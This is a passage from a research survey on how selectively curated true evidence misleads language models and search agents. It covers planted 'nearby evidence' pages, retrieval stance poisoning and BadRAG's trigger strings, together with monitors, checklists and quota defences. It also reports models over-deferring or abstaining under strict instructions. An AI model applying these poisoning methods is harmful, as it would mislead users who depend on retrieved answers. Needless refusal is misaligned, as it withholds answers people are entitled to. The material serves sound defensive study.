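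The success rate therefore measures how often a model accepts a claim that its evidence may not establish. That is a fault in a system that summarizes breaking news, but it isn't the same as believing something false. The success rate also penalizes models for a question with no good answer, since neither "true" nor "false" is justified for an unverified claim.

Still, the models probably accepted many false claims. For the Sydney siege, 61% of the target claims were false, and proprietary models accepted 79% of the claims they were tested on. If those claims had the same mix, the models must have accepted at least 65% of the false ones, even if they accepted every unverified one.

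### Passing the conclusion to a judge

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a second stage of review would catch the error. In one version, a claim passed if at least three of the five runs had accepted it. In the other, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model acted as a judge and read the feed and the five reports. The follow-up reports that, across the model families, the majority vote accepted 60% to 75% of the claims and the judge accepted 58% to 70%.

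These results show that reviewers who get the same selected evidence repeat most of the same errors. Five runs of one model on one feed add no new evidence. The original paper describes the result as a cascade, in which endorsements from several readers make a claim more convincing than the posts alone would, but the data don't show that effect. The DeepSeek model accepted 76.8% of the claims when it read the feeds as an ordinary analyst, so it was, if anything, slightly more sceptical as a judge.

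The experiment covered only one round of review, so it can't show how a mistaken belief would spread through a network of agents. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) studied groups of agents that discussed what each had seen. When a key member lied, discussion raised the share of groups with a majority for the wrong answer by 15.8 percentage points, mainly because groups that had been uncertain shifted to that answer. An agent that sincerely passes on a mistaken inference might have a similar effect, but that study used a deliberate liar.

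### A monitor that asks what each post proves

*Lying with Truths* suggests tracing where posts come from, checking stories for unsupported links, and training models to resist such feeds, but tested none of these defences. The follow-up tested a different one, the Grounded Monitor, on four small models. Its classifier decides whether each post proves the claim by itself, suggests it, counts against it or is irrelevant. If the feed strongly promotes a claim that no single post proves, the monitor warns the model, which may then answer "uncertain".

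The alarm went off for 91.1% of the attack feeds and 4.4% of feeds of ordinary posts in chronological order. With the monitor, the models' accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 points on the feeds with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on those with fictional names. Accuracy meant accepting true claims and declining to accept rumours.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Of the 238 claims in the test, 158 were rumours, so a model that accepted none of them would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor, the four models scored 68.3% to 76.8% on the feeds with fictional names and lower on those with real ones. The warning also included an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the posts only suggested the claim, which may explain some of the improvement.

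The monitor is particularly unreliable for true conclusions that depend on several posts. When the researchers used the same montage procedure to promote true claims, the classifier found a post that proved the claim in only 38.8% of the feeds. For example, no single altitude reading can prove that a plane descended rapidly, but two readings with their times can. The monitor checks each post separately, so it would treat those readings as only suggesting the descent.

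## True answers to a slightly different question

The montage attack needs several posts that a model joins into a false story, but a single true document can be enough to mislead a model if it answers a question very close to the one the user asked. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from the 2017 Academy Awards, where the presenters mistakenly announced *La La Land* as Best Picture and *Moonlight* replaced it a few minutes later. A user asks which film officially won. The model finds an accurate page about the film announced first and names that film as the winner. Zhang and colleagues call this error lazy grounding because the model bases its answer on real evidence without checking that the evidence fits the question.

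They tested it on search agents, which search repeatedly before they answer. Documents of this kind lowered the agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. The effect varied a lot between agents, and in one test the documents made an agent more accurate.

### Changing one detail

Each test began with a benchmark question that had a known answer. The language model GPT-5.4 changed one detail so that the answer changed too, and kept the rest as close to the original as it could. One question asked how many newly appointed academic staff joined the University of Hong Kong in 2024 (123), and its rewrite asked about 2023 (108). Another asked for the person described by a set of clues, and its rewrite asked for that person's brother. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 accepted a rewrite only if the new answer had support, the old answer no longer fitted, and the question had a single definite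 answer.

Zhang and colleagues then generated ten documents, which they call nearby evidence, for each question. Each had a title, a web address, a snippet for the results page and a full page that the agent could open. One document used the rewritten question and the other nine paraphrased it, all with the same answer. The web pages were made up, so the claim that this evidence is factual applies only to the answers. Three annotators checked 40 rewrites and found that the new answer was wrong for the original question in all of them, as intended, but they could verify it as correct for the rewritten question in only 34.

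Whenever an agent searched the web, the system fetched ten real Google results, added the ten planted ones, ranked all 20 by embedding similarity to the query, and returned the top ten. This ranking helps the attack because a page about 2023 shares nearly all its words with a question about 2024. For the one benchmark with its own document collection, the researchers added the planted documents to that collection.

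Zhang and colleagues simulated the web retrieval because publishing the pages on the real web could have contaminated later tests of other agents. A real curator would have to guess the question in advance and get the pages into a search engine that may also consider a site's reputation. Zhang and colleagues think companies could have reason to try. A laptop maker whose cheapest model has slightly less memory than a customer wants could publish an accurate page about the cheapest laptop with that amount of memory, and hope that a shopping agent overlooks the difference.

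### Three agents and four benchmarks

The agents were Tongyi Deep Research (an open model from Alibaba with about 30 billion parameters), GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all using the same search tools. Each agent answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. It answered every question three times with the ordinary search results and three times with the planted documents added. Each cell in the table shows accuracy without the planted documents, then accuracy with them. The figure in brackets is adoption, the share of runs with planted documents in which the agent gave the neighbouring answer.

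| Benchmark | Tongyi | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| xbench (web search) | 69.3% → 52.0% (27.0%) | 65.0% → 52.7% (23.0%) | 74.3% → 71.0% (7.7%) |
| GAIA (assistant tasks) | 66.0% → 57.3% (17.7%) | 59.0% → 53.3% (22.0%) | 62.3% → 57.0% (10.7%) |
| BrowseComp+ (search in a fixed collection) | 27.0% → 19.3% (36.3%) | 31.7% → 22.0% (29.0%) | 43.0% → 52.3% (5.0%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 28.7% → 26.7% (17.7%) | 30.7% → 24.3% (15.0%) | 46.7% → 44.7% (13.7%) |

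Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and six of the drops were statistically significant. All six involved Tongyi or GPT-5 mini, which each lost about 9 points on average. Gemini's gain on one benchmark nearly cancelled its losses on the other three, so it lost only 0.3 points on average.

Every agent gave the neighbouring answer at least sometimes on every benchmark, usually at a higher rate than its drop in accuracy. Many of these answers replaced ones that would have been wrong anyway. On xbench, Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer to 20.7% of the questions it got right without the planted documents and 41.3% of those it got wrong. The second group accounted for about half of its neighbouring answers.

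The agents would probably have given the neighbouring answer some of the time without the attack, since a model can confuse 2023 with 2024 when reading ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happened without the planted documents. The fall in accuracy may also be partly due to the planted documents pushing useful pages out of the results. A comparison with ten harmless documents would show how much of the loss came from missing pages and how much from the agents misusing the planted ones.

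### Opening the planted pages

Tongyi and Gemini had similar accuracy on xbench before the attack, which lowered Tongyi's accuracy by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3. To see why, Zhang and colleagues looked at one run per question for each agent. Planted documents appeared in the search results in all 100 runs for each agent. Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini did so in only two.

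We can't tell from the data whether Gemini was safer because it didn't click. The snippets contained the neighbouring answer, so an agent could copy it without opening a page. Gemini gave that answer in 7.7% of its xbench runs, which suggests that it sometimes copied from the snippets, though it might have made those mistakes anyway. It may also have left the pages closed because it had already noticed that they concerned a different question. Zhang and colleagues mention differences in tool use, context tracking and training as possible causes, but didn't test them.

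The examples fit the idea that Gemini kept track of the question better than Tongyi. Tongyi answered the Hong Kong question with 108, the figure for 2023, while Gemini gave the correct 123. In the question about the person and the brother, Tongyi correctly identified Casey Means from the clues but answered "Calley Means", the brother's name. Gemini also made a mistake of this kind in another case, where it confused a biological order with a family inside that order and copied the neighbouring answer.

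### When a neighbouring answer helps

Gemini's accuracy on BrowseComp+ rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, a statistically clear improvement. One of its runs shows how this can happen. The question described a short-lived games company through clues and asked for the protagonist of a game the company had brought to an old console. Without the planted documents, Gemini picked the wrong game and answered "Bounty Bob". The rewritten question asked for the game's title, so the planted documents named *Venture*. Gemini then looked up the hero of *Venture* and correctly answered "Winky".

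The planted documents had revealed the hardest step. Any rewrite that keeps all the clues and asks for a related fact can reveal such a step, so the average loss of 5.9 points is a net figure that includes cases where the documents helped. A curator who wanted only to cause harm would have to avoid rewrites that reveal an intermediate step.

A true answer to a slightly different question can also mislead an agent that has identified it as the wrong kind of answer. In one case, Tongyi had to find a chemical's identification number in the PubChem database, and the planted documents gave the chemical's molecular weight, 325.8. Tongyi identified the figure as probably a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's number, which matched neither the right answer nor the planted one.

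### Timing, format and repetition

Zhang and colleagues varied the attack on Tongyi to find out what made it stronger. The agent adopted a planted document's answer on 9 of 100 questions when the document appeared early in the search, 10 when it appeared in the middle, and 15 when it appeared late. A difference of six questions could easily be chance. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* found that the stage of the research made a substantial difference, but it tested false documents.

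The format of the documents mattered slightly. Records with a separate answer field produced 23% adoption on GAIA, compared with 19% for ordinary prose. With the prose version, Tongyi's overall accuracy was 60%, the same as without planted documents. The adoption figures show that it missed eight questions it had previously answered correctly, so it must have correctly answered at least eight it had previously missed. Either the documents helped with those or the agent's answers varied by chance.

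Repeating a single answer harmed accuracy far more than planting several different ones. Judging by the published adoption rates, Tongyi had answered 72 of 100 questions correctly without planted documents. It got 49 of 99 right with ten documents that all gave the same neighbouring answer, and 73 of 100 right with ten documents drawn from several different rewrites of the question. This difference in accuracy seems more important than the 15% adoption that the varied documents still produced, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise. Several neighbouring answers may show the model that small details of the question matter, while ten copies of one answer look like agreement. If a larger test confirms the result, diversity reranking might weaken this attack too.

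### What a careful reader can see

Errors from lazy grounding are easier to prevent than errors from the missing studies in the drug example, because the reader can see the mismatch. The page about the university states which year it covers, and the user asked about a different one. A reader can notice this without knowing who chose the page, what they wanted or how many other pages exist. Careful reading can therefore rule out the wrong answer, but the agent still has to find the right one elsewhere or admit that it doesn't know.

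In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage in six small open models, using 959 multiple-choice questions. They wrote three passages for each question. One gave the correct answer, another stated a true fact about a different year, place or person, and the third falsely attached that fact to the year, place or person in the question. The last two therefore pointed to the same wrong answer. The table covers questions that the models could answer correctly from memory.

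| What the model read | Chose the wrong answer the passage suggested |
|---|---|
| True passage about something else | 29.3% |
| False passage | 75.4% |
| True passage about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False passage, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

The true passage did almost no harm once the correct one was present, because the two don't contradict each other. The false passage does contradict the correct one, so a model has to choose between them. Models chose the false answer in 38.1% of cases when the false passage came first and in 3.9% when the correct passage came first. *DRNoise* (2026) similarly reports that a single plausible document that conflicts with the record can mislead research agents even after they have retrieved decisive evidence against it.

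Models can fail even with two short passages, which are an easier test than real search results. When Wang and colleagues separately asked their models whether the true passage applied to the question, the models correctly said that it didn't in 62.4% of cases. Even on questions where a model had recognised the mismatch, it chose the suggested wrong answer 20.3% of the time when it read that passage alone. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, raised these averages considerably. The models also had no chance to reason before answering, so a reasoning model might do better.

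The error was even larger when models couldn't decline to answer. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 questions about Iran in English and Farsi. One question asked which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from, and the prompt added a true statement about his second wife, who was German. Across the questions, such hints cut average accuracy from about 48% to 23% in English and 25% in Farsi. The prompt presented each hint as information and required one of four answers, so following the hint was reasonable for a model that couldn't otherwise identify the answer.

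Language systems had a similar weakness long before search agents existed. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, gave systems a paragraph with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. With the most damaging of several candidate sentences, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, and Jia and Liang attribute much of that decline to unrelated mistakes. The added sentences contained invented facts, but a reader could reject them in the same way, by comparing them with the question.

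### Telling the agent to check

People are bad at comparing an answer with the question when they can no longer see the question. Rogers and Norton, in *The Artful Dodger* (2011), showed viewers a mock debate in which a politician answered a question about illegal drugs by talking about health care. Only 39% of viewers could later pick out the question he had been asked, compared with 88% when the question stayed on the screen during his answer.

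Zhang and colleagues tried a written equivalent for agents, a constraint-checking instruction. It told the agent to keep the original question fixed and identify exactly what each piece of evidence supported before using it. Evidence about a related question could guide the search but couldn't supply the final answer unless it also met the original conditions. In three runs on 100 xbench questions, GPT-5 mini adopted the neighbouring answer 20.7% of the time without the instruction and 14.3% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small. Accuracy without planted documents stayed at about 64%.

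With planted documents present, the instruction raised accuracy only from 52.0% to 53.7%, although most of the drop in adoption of the neighbouring answer came on questions that the agent could answer without those documents. In many of those cases, the agent seems to have avoided the neighbouring answer but made a different mistake. This would be expected if the planted documents had also displaced pages that the agent needed.

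A stricter instruction can make a model too reluctant to answer. Wang and colleagues told their models to use only passages that applied to the question, to ignore outside knowledge, and to abstain if the applicable evidence was missing or conflicting. When the models had only the true but inapplicable passage, they chose the wrong answer it suggested 15.1% of the time instead of 29.3%. Abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, as the instruction required, and correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. But correct answers also fell when the models had only the correct passage, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

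## Whether language models notice missing or conflicting evidence

When a curator leaves out a document, the remaining pages may show no sign of the omission, whereas a page about the wrong year shows which year it covers. To resist this kind of steering, a model has to notice that something is missing or doesn't fit, infer that someone may have arranged this on purpose, and adjust its verdict accordingly.

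In tests, language models often fail to notice missing or conflicting evidence, and their verdicts often fail to reflect what they do notice. Checklists help with both. Almost no research has tested whether models take into account that an interested party may have chosen the documents they read. Usman (2026) came closest in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, warning seven models that a ranking system might have deliberately favoured one viewpoint, but the warning made little difference.

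### Facts missing from clinical notes

AI scribes draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. There are too many notes for people to check, so companies often use a second language model as a judge to check each note against the transcript for errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether such judges can find omissions, which make up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of scribes.

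The researchers built pairs of notes on the same consultation, one clean and one with a single error. In the main test, 293 of the flawed notes lacked a fact and 202 contained an added or altered one. The judge scored each note separately. Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the flawed note got the lower score, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, while a judge scores 0.65 if it ranks 50 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 30 and gets 20 wrong.

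Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of a judge based on one GPT model. The versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Four had instructions to check only whether the transcript supported what the note said. The other four also had instructions to look for missing information, but they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed a similar gap with a Gemini model, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions.

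In practice a judge sees one note, without a clean version to compare it with. The version of the judge with the best paired score flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A judge can search the transcript for a symptom that was invented in the note, but it has no phrase to search for when the note leaves out an allergy. Fox and colleagues point to an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models found deletions much more easily when researchers marked where text had been removed. Marking a real note this way would require already knowing what is missing.

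The remedy was to ask the judge about particular facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. A model listed the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then decided whether the note contained each one. On 131 of the 293 omissions, an ordinary judge scored 0.57. Giving it a list of facts raised the score to 0.63, and requiring a separate answer for each fact on a similar list raised it to 0.79.

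The table shows how well this worked on single notes. The second method also grades each fact's importance and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. The third combines the listing and checking in one prompt and lets the model reason.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps, flag any missing critical fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
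| One prompt with the same procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

How the answers are combined also matters. One missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's average, so flawed notes still contained 92.9% of the listed facts, compared with 95.3% for clean notes. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 2.7 times as many flawed notes as flagging those whose average fell below a cut-off.

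Even the best method missed most omissions. It caught only 4 of 57 when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, and the method with separate steps caught none of these. More reasoning alone raised the ordinary judge's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but scores on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between them and omissions remained.

These judges also had the transcript, which contained every missing fact, so they could have found each one by comparing two texts. A model that receives only the curator's selection has no such text and has to get its list of expected facts from somewhere else.

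### Benefit claims with too few facts

In some fields, written rules list the facts a decision requires. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 questions about unemployment insurance. In 56% of them, they left out one to four facts that an official would need, so the right answer was "inconclusive". One case concerned a worker dismissed for using drugs at work. The law sets five requirements for such cases, and the file might cover only four.

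All the systems received the same statutes and official guidance. With a standard prompt, the four platforms were right on 84% to 90% of the complete cases but on average deferred on only 15% of the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact.

The 15% figure probably understates what the models could do, because the standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" and didn't mention the option of deferring. Afane and colleagues therefore also gave three of the models detailed instructions to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, assume nothing unstated, and check every legal requirement.

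| System | Complete cases, standard / detailed prompt | Incomplete cases, standard / detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% / 90% | 8% / 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% / 88% | 15% / 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% / 68% | 30% / 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% / – | 8% / – |

The instructions made GPT 5.2 defer too often. It caught most of the incomplete cases but got nearly a third of the complete ones wrong. When the researchers added instructions about finding gaps to five other prompting methods, GPT 5.2 did even worse on some complete cases, with accuracy between 50% and 74%. A likely reason is that every file lacks some information, and a general warning doesn't help a model tell which gaps matter. The other two models didn't overcorrect, but they still decided many cases they should have left open.

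Afane and colleagues propose a method, SPEC, that makes the model work through a checklist before deciding. The system first retrieves the relevant law and guidance. One agent turns these into a list of requirements without assessing the case. A second compares each requirement with the stated facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. For each unaddressed requirement, it also decides whether the gap could affect the outcome or the requirement doesn't apply. A third agent reviews this work and can overrule it. If a critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and names the missing facts.

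SPEC was right on 89% of the complete cases and 89% of the incomplete ones. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the fairest comparison is with that model under the detailed instructions. The checklist raised the model's rate of correct deferral from 44% to 89%, with almost no loss of accuracy on complete cases. Much of the benefit came from keeping the steps separate, since combining the three agents into one lowered overall accuracy to 78%.

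A checklist can show that a fact is missing but not why. SPEC's rules forbid the system to assume that a missing fact favours either side. This is reasonable when a claimant may not know which facts matter, but it rules out the inference behind unraveling, that a party stays silent because the fact would hurt its case. The system therefore treats an employer who withholds an unfavourable record like one who never had it, unless a legal duty to produce documents changes this. The checklist also can't detect selective evidence if the selection includes something favourable on every requirement.

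Without a checklist, a model's stated confidence may barely fall when half its evidence is removed. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-4o, a now outdated model, maths problems with worked explanations. When they removed about half the sentences from the explanations, its accuracy fell from 97% to 77%, but its stated confidence fell only from 99% to 96%.

### Conflicts that don't reach the verdict

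A model can also give a one-sided answer when it has read evidence for both sides. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The models read evidence collected by human annotators and could answer that it supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. In the prompt, Xu explained when to answer "conflicting", instructed the models not to reduce such cases to one side, and included three worked examples.

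Mistral Small 4 still chose one side on 21.3% of the claims, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29.3%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30.0% and gpt-oss-120b on 48.0%. With a neutral prompt that only named the four options, the rates were between 59% and 64%.

To find out whether the models had overlooked the conflict, Xu showed them the same claims and evidence in a new conversation. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and the models had to quote a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where a one-sided verdict was correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. The other two models failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, because they often denied conflicts that they had reported the first time.

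In a second experiment, the models listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. This reduced one-sided verdicts from 44 to 27 for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 45 to 33 for Claude Sonnet 5. In about two thirds of the remaining one-sided verdicts, the model had just listed evidence against its own verdict. However, some of the improvement came from the models mislabeling one-sided evidence as conflicting.

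These results show that the models could recognise a conflict when asked, but not whether they were aware of it when they gave the first verdict. The labels are also uncertain, because Xu planned an independent check of them but didn't complete it. Moreover, a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence can be reasonable. For example, the evidence refutes the claim that face masks cause hypoxia in healthy people, but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Many careful readers would call the claim refuted, although that verdict hides the qualification from anyone who relies on it. Likewise, a reader who saw all 20 studies in the drug example would be right to think that the drug probably doesn't work, although eight studies favour it.

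Asking several models doesn't necessarily reveal the conflict. Xu also tested a panel of three older models that decided by majority vote. In 13 of 27 one-sided verdicts, one member had declined to choose a side but was outvoted.

The gap between recognising a problem and acting on it is even wider when a model receives a wrong answer that it could check. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran over ten million trials with twelve models. In one illustration, a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the right answer is 127. They asked models to judge a supplied answer and, in separate trials, to solve the same problem with that answer available. When solving logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they correctly rejected when judging.

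Models also differ in how much they use information about a source's reliability. In one test in *What Counts as Evidence?*, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two track records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, but Qwen's choices didn't change on average.

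Prompts can narrow this gap in some models. For Qwen3.5-27B, swapping the records initially changed the choice by only 1 percentage point. Restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect to about 26 points, and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. For the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout, although the model could usually identify the better source.

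### Counting the same evidence twice

A record can also mislead by repeating the same evidence. In the drug example, twelve restatements of favourable studies raised a naive reader's estimate from 16% to 96%. To avoid this, a model has to notice that several documents share a source and give them less weight.

Models can distinguish repeated reports from independent ones when the text states where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 percentage points, and having a second person pass on the same report moved them by about 6. When the second person instead reported a separate observation, the choices moved by a further 59 points. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.4 was 75 points. Both models did more than count the people reporting, but the experiment had no exact right answer for how far their choices should have moved.

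Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test that does. Two sources each issue three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how closely the errors in one source's reports were correlated, from fully independent reports to exact copies. By their formulas, a reader who starts at 50% and sees three agreeing reports from one source should conclude:

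| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. This is correct for copies but discards information in all the other rows. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 such problems with and without the instruction, and measured the squared distance between each model's answer and the exact probability.

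When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which took their answers from almost exact to off by the equivalent of about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the instruction, but its answers improved slightly because they had been poor to begin with. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost accuracy when the reports were independent and gained about as much when they were copies.

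The instruction is therefore useful only if a model overcounts and the documents are close to copies. Three newspaper rewrites of one press release are close to copies. Three research teams that analyse the same data in different ways provide more evidence than one report, but less than three independent studies would. The prompts in this experiment stated how reliable the reports were and how they depended on each other. Retrieved documents rarely include this information, and a curator who rewrites the same study twelve times has good reason to hide that the versions share a source.

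### Warning a model about the selection

None of the experiments so far gave a model any reason to suspect the person who chose its evidence. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) comes closer, using stories in which the people who supply information aren't fully cooperative. Models tended to notice prominent reasons for suspicion but overlook less prominent evidence that cleared someone. The pilot used only two stories, so it can't show how general this pattern is.

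Usman tested a warning about selection on seven open-weight models. It was similar to a one-line hint about hidden numbers that had greatly reduced selection neglect among Enke's human participants. Each model read 45 short posts about remote work, of which 35 favoured one side and 10 were neutral. The model then made six decisions for a company, such as whether to require office attendance. Each decision was scored 0 for the office-centred option, 1 for the mixed option and 2 for the remote-centred option.

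Without a warning, switching the record from mostly pro-office to mostly pro-remote moved the decisions by an average of 0.60 points towards remote work. The effect ranged from 0.11 points for LFM2.5 to 1.02 for OLMo 3. In another condition, the models read a notice before the posts that an untrusted ranking system had chosen them and "may have intentionally overrepresented one viewpoint". The notice included instructions not to treat the number of posts on each side as representative and to judge each claim on its merits.

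By Usman's measure, the warning reduced the effect by an average of 0.025 points, which could easily be due to chance. OLMo 3 improved the most, from 1.02 to 0.84, but three models became slightly more susceptible.

This is good evidence that a general warning doesn't reliably protect models of this kind, but it's a limited test of whether they can reason about a curator. The notice didn't say who controlled the ranking, what they wanted or how many posts they had to choose from. A model that followed the notice would still have read 35 arguments for one side and none for the other, and judging each on its merits wouldn't supply the missing arguments. Usman also didn't ask the models whether they thought the selection was slanted, so the results don't show whether a model didn't believe the warning or believed it and failed to adjust.

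In a more direct test, researchers would tell some copies of a model who chose the documents, what that party's interest was and how many documents it had. Other copies would read the same documents with a note that a neutral archivist had picked them at random. The researchers could then ask each copy, in separate questions, what the unseen documents probably contained and what its verdict was. Comparing the two answers would show whether the model had drawn an inference from how the documents were chosen and whether it had used that inference in its verdict.

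Newer models may need the warning less. Usman also tested three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, with the same kind of one-sided record. None of the 18 combinations of version and decision showed a statistically significant effect, although the largest estimated shifts were 0.40 points. The agents didn't receive the warning, so the experiment can't show whether they would have used it. It also can't show whether they resisted because they noticed the slant or because they held firm views about remote work.

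Because the effect varied so much, Usman suggests measuring it for each model and decision before deployment. The tester shows the model five posts from one side, then five matching posts from the other, and compares its decisions. Usman checked this short test on three of the seven models, whose results had not been used to design it. Across their 18 combinations of model and decision, the test correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 sizeable effects of the full record. At the chosen cut-off, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 13. The test can show that a model is easy to steer without relying on the model to notice missing or conflicting evidence.

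Another approach is to correct for the selection afterwards. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes a method for research agents, which decide as they go what to search for, which documents to open and when to stop. Readers can't tell from a slanted final report which of these steps caused the slant. The proposed correction estimates what the full pool of candidate documents would have shown, using the pool itself and a log of the probability that the agent would select each document and reach each round of searching. The estimate is correct on average if every document had some chance of selection, but this guarantee doesn't cover documents that a curator would never let through.

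## Retrieval with a fixed quota for each side

A system can also balance the passages before the model reads them, so that the model doesn't have to detect a missing side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* tested a quota of two supporting passages, two opposing passages and one neutral passage in every five. Together with a short instruction, this quota removed nearly all of the average slant that one-sided passages had caused in answers to 210 controversial questions. But none of those questions had an agreed answer. When the evidence favours one side, showing equal numbers of passages for each side hides this.

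Retrieval can be unbalanced even without an attacker. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) found that retrievers favoured supporting documents over opposing ones for neutrally worded questions, although the collection itself was balanced.

### From selective facts to stance poisoning

*BadRAG* (2024) describes an early attack that uses true material, called Selective-Fact as an Attack. The attacker collects real news articles that criticise a subject, makes passages from them, and adds a string of text that makes the retriever fetch them only when a question mentions the subject. Ten such passages raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were negative from 0.22% to 72% for questions about Donald Trump, and from 3% to 79% for questions about TikTok. When the researchers wrote hostile passages themselves instead of using real articles, only 4% of the answers about Trump were negative. They think GPT-4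 detected that the hostile passages were malicious, but they didn't test this.

The attack involved more than selection, because the attacker needed access to the retriever's inner workings to compute the strings. A negative answer about a politician also isn't necessarily wrong.

*Factual Yet One-Sided* studied a simpler version without such strings, in which someone adds factually correct passages from one side of a dispute to shift a system's answers. The paper calls this stance poisoning. The researchers took 42 topics from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against public policies, and used five questions on each. A language model used ProCon's material to write seven short passages for each side of each topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 passages and, after reviewing doubtful cases, found that the source material supported every checkable claim. The study is therefore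 better evidence than Wu and Saxena's that true passages can shift answers, although the check didn't establish that ProCon's material was correct.

To measure the shift, GPT-5 mini labelled each answer as supporting (+1), neutral towards (0) or opposing (−1) the claim in the question. The stance score is the average of these labels, excluding refusals and blocked answers. For example, 100 supporting, 60 neutral and 50 opposing answers give a score of (100 − 50)/210, or about +0.24.

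The researchers added two, four, five or seven passages per topic, all from the same side. On average, these made up 6.4%, 11.9%, 14.4% or 18.9% of the ProCon passages on the topic. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from the five closest passages. Its score was +0.043 with nothing added, +0.373 with seven supporting passages per topic, and −0.325 with seven opposing ones.

The attacker's passages filled fewer than two of the five places on average, whereas Wu and Saxena's articles had filled nearly all of them. A curator can therefore shift answers without supplying most of the passages the model reads. However, the prompt required a direct answer based only on the documents and did not allow the model to call them insufficient. The shift might be smaller in a system that lets the model express doubt or use information from its training.

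### How the quota works

The retriever fetches the 50 passages closest to the question. A language model with 355 million parameters, trained to recognise stance, labels each of the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. The system takes the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If it can't find enough of one kind, it looks for more among the passages ranked 21 to 50. If there still aren't enough, it fills the remaining places with the highest-ranked passages left, whatever their stance.

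Suppose the five closest passages all support a policy, the sixth and eighth oppose it, and the seventh is neutral. Ordinary retrieval would give the model the five supporting passages. With the quota, the model gets the top two supporting passages, both opposing passages and the neutral one.

The last part of the defence is a debiasing instruction. It warns the model that the documents may over-represent one position, and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and reflect any real disagreement in its answer.

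The quota works without identifying planted passages, unlike BiasDef, which tries to filter them out. After the attacker's largest additions, about one of the five selected passages still came from the attacker. The quota reduces the slant mainly by placing opposing passages alongside the attacker's.

### How much of the slant disappeared

The table gives Claude's stance scores. In each cell, the first figure is for added supporting passages and the second for added opposing ones.

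| Added share | No defence | Quota alone | Quota and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | +0.115 / −0.129 | +0.043 / +0.010 | −0.005 / −0.019 |
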